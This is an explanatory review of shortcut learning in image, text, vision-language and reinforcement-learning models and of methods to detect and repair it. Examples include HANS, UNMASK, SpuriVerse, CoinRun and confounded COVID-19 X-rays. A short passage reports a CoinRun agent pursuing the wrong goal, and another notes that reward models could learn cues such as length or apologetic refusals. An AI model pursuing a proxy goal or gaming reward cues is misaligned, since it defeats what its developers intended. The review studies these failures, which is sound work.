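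### Why the results differ

Most of the more recent user studies did not test whether people can find an unknown cue by looking at saliency maps. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked participants to mark spurious concepts in models that base their predictions on visual patterns or words people can understand. The instructions explained the problem with the example of wolves and snow, and the researchers had added possible spurious concepts to one model's list. The participants were in a similar position to people who know what kind of cue to expect.

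In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision each viewed 60 maps and rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can't show whether people would find a shortcut. If a map correctly revealed that a model relied on a hospital tag, it should get a low trust rating.

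The older results are compatible if we account for their different conditions. Maps helped people most when the cue was visible in the pictures, covered a large area and largely determined the answer, as snow and bamboo did. They helped less with a small tag, even when people knew there might be a cue. The blur barely showed up in the maps. On pictures without the cue, the only clear success came from a classifier trained on the maps of many models with known answers.

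Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to take pictures that contain it and compute maps for the class that the cue appeared with in training. Someone who doesn't know the cue can look through maps of training pictures from every class, but a hospital that buys a finished model may not have those pictures.

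## Do these methods work on language models, vision-language models and agents?

Out-of-distribution tests have exposed shortcuts in language models, vision-language models and agents. They work whenever a tester can create cases where the cue no longer goes with the right answer, whether the cue is the word "not", a bird feeder or the end of a game level. Saliency maps work less well on text and games, because many cues there have no single location to highlight. A newer problem is that models trained on much of the web may already have seen the test or something very similar.

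### An argument test without the argument

In 2019, BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77.0% on a test of reasoning about arguments, after training on only 1,210 examples. Untrained people averaged 79.8%. The task is to choose which of two statements connects a claim and a reason. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

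Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, suspected that the wording of the questions revealed the answers. In 64% of the questions, only one of the two statements contained "not", and choosing that statement was right 61% of the time. They trained BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason, and the best run still scored 71.2% even though there was no argument left to complete.

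The balanced test removes the cues by adding a copy of each question with the opposite claim. For example, when the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each statement is right once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the claim scores exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50.4% on this test, and its best run scored 53.3%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The balanced test supports this for BERT trained on that small dataset, but a larger dataset might have taught it more. On the original test questions, the word "not" pointed to the right statement just 52% of the time, so it can't have been the only cue, and BERT must have combined many weaker ones.

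### Word overlap in inference models

A related task, natural language inference, asks whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined MNLI, a standard training set with 392,702 sentence pairs. When the second sentence used only words from the first, the first usually did imply it. MNLI had 2,158 pairs that fitted this pattern and only 261 that contradicted it. The researchers therefore suspected models of using three shortcuts:

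| Shortcut | A sentence supposedly implies | Example where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't imply "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The artist slept" |

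The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always correct on the first half. On the second half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, far worse than guessing. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

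Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern. People recruited online averaged 76% and did about equally well whether the right answer was "implies" (75%) or "doesn't imply" (77%).

Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data largely solved the problem on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same. To check whether the models had just memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on templates left out of training. It did well on some but scored 0% on pairs in which a passive first sentence implies the second. The remaining training pairs included many in which a passive first sentence did not imply the second, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive sentence never implies the second.

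Better pretraining also helps. In experiments from 2026, BERT scored about 52% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI, barely better than answering "implies" every time. RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design but much more pretraining, scored 74.5%.

### Automating the search with UNMASK

Those scores come from Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, who automated the work of guessing the cues. Their method has five steps:

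1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might be cues. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program removes faulty and duplicate patterns, then keeps those that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 10.
3. The researchers check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the cue is present but the label is wrong.
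4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the right answer. The line of code confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the answer.
5. The researchers measure how far the probability of the label changes, on average:

effect = mean of [ p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text) ]

They counted a cue as confirmed if removing it caused a statistically significant fall of more than 3 percentage points. They confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

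| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Effect of removal | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence much longer than the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT |
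| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. But they had only 27 rewritten examples for that cue, and its average effect was larger than that of some confirmed cues, so the test was probably too small to detect the effect. The RoBERTa results are better evidence, because in all three training runs RoBERTa was insensitive to three cues that BERT used.

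Rewriting a text could also change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the cue, but a check on film reviews makes this less of a concern. When the rewriting removed words such as "terrible" but kept the reviewer's opinion, BERT's predictions barely changed, and none of the 13 cues tested was confirmed. In an audit of 100 rewritten examples, the original answer was still correct for 94.

People still have to decide which cues are spurious. In a set of online comments, removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by about 50 percentage points, which is a serious flaw in a moderation tool. The method also flagged insults such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

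BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, and these interventions don't show which shortcuts the newer models use. The researchers also applied the first two steps to RewardBench 2, a dataset for testing reward models, which score chatbot answers. Length, formatting and apologetic refusals correlated with which answers people preferred. A reward model could learn these cues, but the researchers had none to test.

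### Attribution methods for text

For text, an attribution method gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether the highest scores fall on a shortcut. They inserted invented tokens into film reviews and online comments so that these tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the others, a token did so only if a second one was also present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens.

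They confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. The models were almost 100% accurate on texts where only the inserted tokens indicated the label, while models trained on the original texts scored 50%. The researchers then measured precision:

precision = (shortcut tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The table shows the average over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order.

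| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 98% | 61% |
| Gradient times input | 44% | 82% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 44% | 88% |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 65% | 84% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 83% | 85% |

As with images, a method that works on one architecture may fail on another. The simplest method was almost perfect at finding shortcut tokens in BERT but was the worst for the LSTM. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did well on the LSTM but found fewer than half of the shortcut tokens in BERT.

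Small details of the method also affected precision. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list, and the method has to reduce it to one score. If the gradient is (3, −3), its size is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, but its mean is zero because the two values cancel out. When Bastings and colleagues used the mean instead of the size, precision for BERT fell to between 34% and 46%.

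Invented tokens are easy to spot in a saliency map because they are unusual and have a definite position. Reliance on word overlap is harder to detect. Given "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", a model has to use "doctor", "paid" and "actor" whether it understands the sentences or just counts shared words, so highlighting those words doesn't show which it did. Bastings and colleagues likewise doubt that people could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

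### SpuriVerse: starting from a model's mistakes

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are trained on data too large and varied for anyone to list every possible spurious cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore started from a strong model's mistakes, as CounterAnimals did with CLIP. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then picked out 1,717 mistakes that a spurious cue could explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those.

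For each remaining question, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say that it is raining on a sunny day, so all twenty pictures would show sunshine and ten would include an umbrella. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue, which left 124 cases.

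With ten pictures of each kind, 30 points is a difference of three pictures. A model that was 50% accurate on both kinds would show a drop that large by chance about 13% of the time, and any of three models could meet this threshold in each case. Some of the 124 cases may therefore not involve a spurious cue. A few of the mistakes, such as taking a mannequin for a person, look more like ordinary misperception.

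The researchers tested 15 models on the original pictures, the generated pictures with the cue, and random questions from the same benchmarks. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with cue | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
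| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original pictures. GPT-4o had already gotten these pictures wrong, so its low score is unsurprising, but the other models often made the same mistakes. The gap in scores between the original pictures and the random questions may overstate the effect of the cues, because the original questions could also be harder in other ways. Newer models may score higher.

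Instructions helped somewhat. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when Yang and colleagues told it to describe possible spurious features and answer without using them, and to 25.0% when they asked it only to reason step by step.

### Does fine-tuning on some cues help with others?

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on some of the cases and tested them on cases with different cues. The table gives their accuracy on original pictures with new cues and on random questions, averaged over five splits of the data.

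| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 11B, new cues | Llama, random questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, new cues | Qwen, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and random questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The improvement clearly transferred to new cues. After fine-tuning on generated pictures, Qwen gained 43.2 points on them but lost 14.0 points on random questions. Its overall score would rise only if misleading questions made up more than 14.0 / (14.0 + 43.2), or about 24%, of the questions it received. In the original benchmarks, the human reviewers judged that a spurious cue had misled GPT-4o on only 194 of 55,911 questions, or 0.3%.

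The researchers suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole picture, and that their accuracy on random questions fell because they had relied on shortcuts there. But the most obvious answer was wrong in every generated example, so the models could instead have learned to distrust obvious answers, which would help with new cues but hurt accuracy elsewhere. A tester could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the fine-tuned models also reject obvious answers in pictures without a misleading cue.

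### SpurLens: ranking pictures by the cue

*SpurLens* searches for cues without first needing a model to make a mistake. For an object such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists things that often appear near it, such as a road. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly they show each of these things. The researchers ask the model whether it sees the object in the highest- and lowest-ranked pictures, using three versions of the question, and compare the shares of "yes" answers. They do this separately for pictures with and without the object.

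The table shows the results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, averaged over types of object.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
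| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models missed more objects without the cue and reported more absent objects with it. For example, LLaVA sometimes reported a bird when the picture showed only a bird feeder. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, did better than Qwen2-VL on COCO. But on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, when the cue was present, it reported absent objects more often than Qwen2-VL (18.8% against 12.1%).

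For each object, *SpurLens* keeps the cue with the largest gap out of as many as 32. This exaggerates the average gap because some gaps will be large by chance, but a comparison with a random baseline suggests that the effect is still real. The pictures are also not edited copies, so they may differ in more than the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same criticism and therefore argue for removing cues directly.

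In another experiment, the researchers deleted the sections of each picture containing the object before the model processed them. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The model may have been responding partly to the unusual gaps, but both sets had them, so they don't explain the difference on their own.

### What "unseen" means for a model trained on the web

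When a model is trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, it is hard to guarantee that a test differs from the training data. Even if the training data contain no copy of a test picture, they may contain others in the same style. Sketches, for example, test whether a model can recognise objects without photographic texture only if it hasn't already learned from sketches.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested how near-duplicates of test images in the training data affect CLIP's performance. They found that CLIP's training set, LAION-400M, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches. The ImageNet training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them.

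For each test sketch, they then removed every training picture that was more similar to it than any ImageNet picture was. This removed about 8.3 million of the 201 million training pictures. When they trained CLIP again, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Networks trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%, so near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

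But CLIP had still trained on millions of other sketches and paintings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings, paintings and graphics, and found that at least 6.4% of a similarly reduced training set, or about 12 million images, were renditions. They then trained CLIP on only 57 million natural images. This model did much worse on renditions, and they conclude that much of CLIP's earlier success came from having seen such styles in training.

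The two results are compatible. CLIP can classify a sketch without a near-copy of it in the training data, but it does better when the training data include many sketches. Its high score on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise shapes in an unfamiliar style. Outsiders can't run this check on models whose training data are secret.

With language models, testers can instead write new questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues had people write more than 1,000 problems similar in style and difficulty to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the originals. Scores tended to drop more for models that were more likely to generate the original problems, which suggests partial memorisation.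 The strongest models at the time had only small drops.

Testing a model on new questions can reveal memorised answers, but it may not reveal shortcuts, because the new questions may contain the same cues as the old ones. Even question-answering datasets from different sources sometimes share cues.

### The agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can easily test an agent on new ones. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that learns to go to the far right therefore earns the same reward as one that learns to go to the coin, on every training level and in every i.i.d. test.

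In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places to separate the two rules. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it pursued the wrong goal, often running past the coin to the end of the level. When the researchers also moved the coin in a few per cent of the training levels, the problem became much less common.

Hilton and colleagues had already applied attribution to a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). The agent's network chose the next move and estimated how much reward was still to come. They used a version of integrated gradients to divide this estimate among features in a hidden layer. Some features responded to coins, which generally raised the estimate, and others to enemies or saws, which lowered it.

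They tested part of this explanation by changing the network's weights so that it no longer detected certain hazards. For instance, an agent that couldn't detect saws failed at saws much more often. This is good evidence that the feature affected the agent's behaviour as well as its estimate of the reward.

The same evidence doesn't show whether an agent is trying to reach the coin. In training, a visible coin means the reward is close, so the estimate should rise when the coin appears, even if the agent is only running to the right. Making the agent unable to detect coins might not settle the question in ordinary levels either, because an agent that heads for the right-hand end will reach the coin anyway. To distinguish the two goals, the tester has to move the coin away from that end.

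## How should tests and saliency maps be combined?

Saliency maps can suggest a cue that nobody had thought of, and tests can show whether the model relies on it. A sensible order is therefore to start with the maps, test the cues they suggest, and check the maps again after any fix to the model.

### A procedure in five steps

| Step | What a positive result means | What a negative result means |
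|---|---|---|
| 1. Look for possible cues in saliency maps and errors | The cue is worth testing | Very little, because maps can miss blur, colour casts and absent cues |
| 2. Change only the cue and measure the model's output | The output depends on the cue in these pictures | It doesn't depend on the cue here, unless the edits failed or another cue compensated |
| 3. Measure accuracy in each group of cue and label | The model makes more errors where the cue and label disagree | The cue costs little accuracy, within the margin of error |
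| 4. Repair the model, then repeat steps 2 and 3 on new pictures | If the effect shrinks, the model relies less on this cue | If it doesn't, the repair failed or there were too few exceptions to learn from |
| 5. Look for other cues in the repaired model | Another cue needs the same treatment | The model passes for the cues tested, but may use others |

A good place to start is to compare saliency maps for the predicted and the correct class on the model's mistakes. It also helps to group the errors by any recorded details, such as hospital or scanner, and to ask the people who collected the data what else differed between the classes, since they may know about a cue that no map would show.

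Testers can also check the data for a cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each detect one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, the property is available as a shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A positive result doesn't show that a particular model uses the property, but a negative result is more useful because a model can't learn a correlation that isn't in its data.

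The tester should use new pictures for the second step, because testing a cue on the pictures that suggested it makes false alarms more likely. Even on new pictures, testing 20 harmless cues at the usual 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Editing comes before the group comparison because it isolates the cue when placebo edits are used as a control.

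A model can respond to a cue without making more mistakes. If removing the grass lowers the probability of "dog" from 99% to 90%, the model uses the grass but still gives the right answer. The third step therefore measures how much the cue matters on real pictures. A gap in accuracy between groups could also mean that one group is harder, but that is less likely if the editing test has already shown that the model depends on the cue. Finding no gap is weaker evidence when the rare group is small. If a model classifies all 100 pictures in a group correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 3%.

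### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that several of these networks were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, then correlated perfectly with the disease. They call this worst-case confounding.

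They trained networks in the same way on two datasets:

| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 from scientific publications and websites | 112,120 from one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596 from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia |

DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of about 0.99 for both sets of networks on held-out X-rays from the dataset each was trained on. On the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 for one set and 0.70 for the other. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected Dataset II to cause fewer problems because its X-rays came from a single region, but networks trained on it also did badly on the other dataset.

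They then checked other explanations for the fall. It also occurred in simpler models, so network size wasn't the cause. The positive X-rays in Dataset I might also have shown clearer signs of disease, since many came from publications, while those in Dataset II came from anyone with a positive laboratory test. But the fall remained when the researchers counted X-rays in Dataset II as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These results made a shortcut a more likely explanation but didn't show what it was.

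To find possible cues, they used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines instead of using one. The baselines were training X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Looking at many maps was important. Janizek says in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems only become clear across many.

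The researchers also trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also often added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the borders. Because the generators were trained on the X-rays and not on the classifiers, these changes showed only how the two sources differed. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so the changes together were enough to change their predictions, but this test doesn't show which change mattered.

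DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited one feature at a time. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive ones. As a control, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. The paper reports the results as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which the table converts to probabilities of COVID-19.

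| Edit | Before | After | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray gets the marker from a positive one | 0.0001% | 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive X-ray gets the marker from a negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray has its shoulders moved up | 0.001% | 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

None of these edits would have changed the diagnosis at a threshold of 50%, so a test that counted only switched predictions would have missed all three effects. The random patches are a good control for the damage that editing does. A stricter control would swap markers between two X-rays from the same source, to check that the marker's style matters and not just new lettering. The figures describe individual X-rays, so they don't show how often a marker would lead to a wrong diagnosis.

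A group comparison could have measured that, but it would have needed positive X-rays with the markers typical of negative ones, and negative X-rays with the markers typical of positive ones. With worst-case confounding, the training sources contain no such X-rays. The other dataset can't fully make up for their absence, because some shortcuts may work there too. For example, the patient's position differed between positive and negative X-rays in similar ways in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, and that testing at new hospitals may not be enough to detect a bad model.

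### Why encoding a cue is not the same as using it

DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks trained to predict a patient's sex from X-rays in one dataset could still do so in the other. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore have used sex as a shortcut that worked in both datasets, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. Networks often encode information they don't use in their predictions. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), which combines several kinds of shortcut test for medical images, notes that other programs can often recover sensitive attributes from a network's internal features.

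Suppose the last layer of a network contains two numbers, one for fluid around the lungs and one for the patient's age, and the network calculates

score = 2 × fluid + w × age

The network encodes age in this layer, so a second program that reads the layer can recover it perfectly whatever the value of w. But the network uses age only if w isn't zero, because changing the age doesn't affect the score when w is 0.

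Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test for this difference. They vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute and check whether its errors change too. This is useful for attributes such as age, which nobody can easily edit out of an X-ray. For fluid around the lungs, the test works as follows:

1. Train a network with two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age, that share the same internal features.
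2. Multiply the age output's influence on those features by a factor λ. A positive λ makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes age harder to recover.
3. Freeze the features, train a new output to predict age from them, and measure its average error in years. A small error means strong encoding.
4. Measure how much the rates of correct and false alarms for the diagnosis vary with age.
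5. Repeat this for 25 values of λ, with five training runs each, and calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the unfairness from step 4.

In the second step, the training signal for the shared features is

∇(diagnosis loss) + λ · ∇(age loss)

A negative correlation, where models become fairer as they encode less information about age, is evidence of a shortcut. Brown and colleagues also made a biased version of the X-ray data, with a larger age difference between patients with and without fluid, and a balanced version with no age difference. The last row of the table is for a model that recognises skin conditions.

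| Task and data | Difference in average age between classes | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid, balanced data | Removed | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The biased and balanced data provide the clearest evidence that encoding a cue is different from using it. Among models that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by an average of 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data, but only 1.6% after training on the balanced data. An auditor who measured only the encoding would have judged these models equally risky.

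Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't explain the acne model's unfairness, although the model encoded age strongly and did much worse for some ages than others. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation for acne is almost the same as the one they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Only one of the two is statistically significant, but each has a standard error of about 0.1, which is large compared with the difference between them.

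In another experiment, the fairness of models that detected enlarged hearts clearly depended on how strongly they encoded race. Some of the models that encoded it less strongly were fairer and just as accurate. For models that detected fluid, improving fairness across ages made them somewhat less accurate. Age can be medically relevant, so Brown and colleagues count its influence as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and users have to decide what "considerably" means.

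The test trains new models, so a hospital that has bought a finished model would still need to test that model. Achara and colleagues also object that such tests measure shortcuts without giving developers the information they need to reduce them.

### Comparing ways to repair a model

Collecting better data is probably the most reliable fix. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays. They found that changing the data made a large difference, while changing the network's architecture made little. Janizek also told the Allen School that existing methods for reducing a shortcut's effect don't work if the cue and the disease always occur together.

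If the data contain at least a few exceptions, developers have more options. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to repair a network that has already learned a shortcut:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equally many pictures from each group.
- Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, continues training the whole network with more weight on the groups where it does worst.
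- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, then removes that component from every picture's features.
- RR-ClArC uses the same direction v but adds a penalty to the training loss, λ · (∇score · v)², which discourages the network from responding to the cue.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered pictures that change the network's prediction. A teacher checks whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

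Delzer and Bender tested these methods on nine datasets, including artificial squares, celebrity photographs and tissue slides. Eight of the datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation pictures, and each rare group had eight training and two validation pictures. The table shows test accuracy averaged over the nine datasets, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them.

| Method | Needs group labels | Average over groups | Worst group |
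|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Yes | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | No | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But on one version of the tissue slides, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% without improving the average. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the reason, partly because it takes an expert to judge whether an altered slide is realistic.

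The comparison also favoured CFKD. Bender helped to develop the method, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods didn't have. The teacher stood in for a human expert, who would have to check thousands of altered pictures. DFR works best with pictures the network hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse training pictures. The network already classified most of these perfectly, so DFR could learn little from them. The results are good evidence about repair when the data contain very few exceptions, but they don't show that CFKD would also do best with more data.

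### Choosing a repair with two validation pictures

Each repair method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or the layer to change. For the four methods that use group labels, Delzer and Bender chose the settings based on average group accuracy on the validation pictures. When a group has only two pictures, its accuracy can be 0%, 50% or 100%, so with four groups, a single picture in that group changes the average by 12.5 percentage points.

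Suppose a rare group has only two validation pictures, and a poor repair is right on 40% of the group. It will classify both pictures correctly 16% of the time (0.4²), so if a developer tries 50 settings that are all this poor, about eight will get a perfect score on that group. A good repair that is right 80% of the time will misclassify at least one picture 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). The developer could easily choose a poor repair over a good one, and trying more settings makes it more likely that a poor one will get a perfect score by chance.

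Similarly, in the experiments on one version of the hair-colour task, P-ClArC scored best on the validation pictures when applied after the first layer, but applying it after the sixth would have been best on the test pictures. Wrong group labels made the choice harder still. When Delzer and Bender used labels from spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar saliency maps, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on one version of the smiling task was only 57.0%, compared with 68.7% with correct labels. Another setting among the 20 with the best validation scores would have done about as well as the repair with correct labels, but the validation results gave no reason to choose it.

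DFR and Group DRO have fewer settings, so a lucky choice was less likely. A developer who has very few exceptions may therefore do better with a simple method, or gain more from collecting another 50 exceptions than from trying another repair. The final test also needs a separate set of exceptions, because the chosen model's validation score is likely to be too high.

### When repairing one cue strengthens another

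Delzer and Bender studied one cue at a time, but real pictures often contain several. To study how cues interact, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures in which a car is pasted onto a background beside another object. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of the cars of each type have a matching background, such as an alley for city cars or a forest road for country cars. Likewise, 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for city cars or a cow for country cars. The two cues are independent within each class, so only 0.25% of the pictures (0.05 × 0.05) have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

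The test pictures include every combination of label, background and object equally often. Li and colleagues first calculated an ordinary accuracy, which weights each combination by its share of the training data. They then measured how far accuracy fell when the background, the object or both disagreed with the label. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Training method | Cues with labels | Ordinary accuracy | Change, background disagrees | Change, object disagrees | Change, both disagree |
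|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 97.6% | −15.3 points | −11.2 points | −69.2 points |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 points | −26.9 points | −56.5 points |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 points | −0.5 points | −54.9 points |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 points | −3.6 points | −16.4 points |

A developer who knew only about the background would have seen that gap shrink from 15.3 points to 4.2 and might have considered the model repaired. But the gap for the object had more than doubled, probably because the object became the easiest remaining way to reduce the training loss once the background was less useful. The repair raised accuracy when both cues disagreed from 28.4% to 39.5%, but it made the model worse on cars with a familiar background and an unusual object.

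Using labels for both cues reduced all three gaps but lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 points. Another method discarded training pictures until all the groups were the same size. With labels for both cues, its ordinary accuracy was only 71.1%, because every group had to be cut to the size of the rarest combination.

Some methods try to avoid labels by inferring the cue from the mistakes of a network early in training. On UrbanCars, the results of one such method, EIIL, depended on how long that network had trained. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions mostly followed the background, and EIIL reduced the background gap to 4.2 points but increased the object gap to 24.7. After two passes, the network relied more on the object, and EIIL reduced the object gap to 6.8 points but increased the background gap to 21.5.

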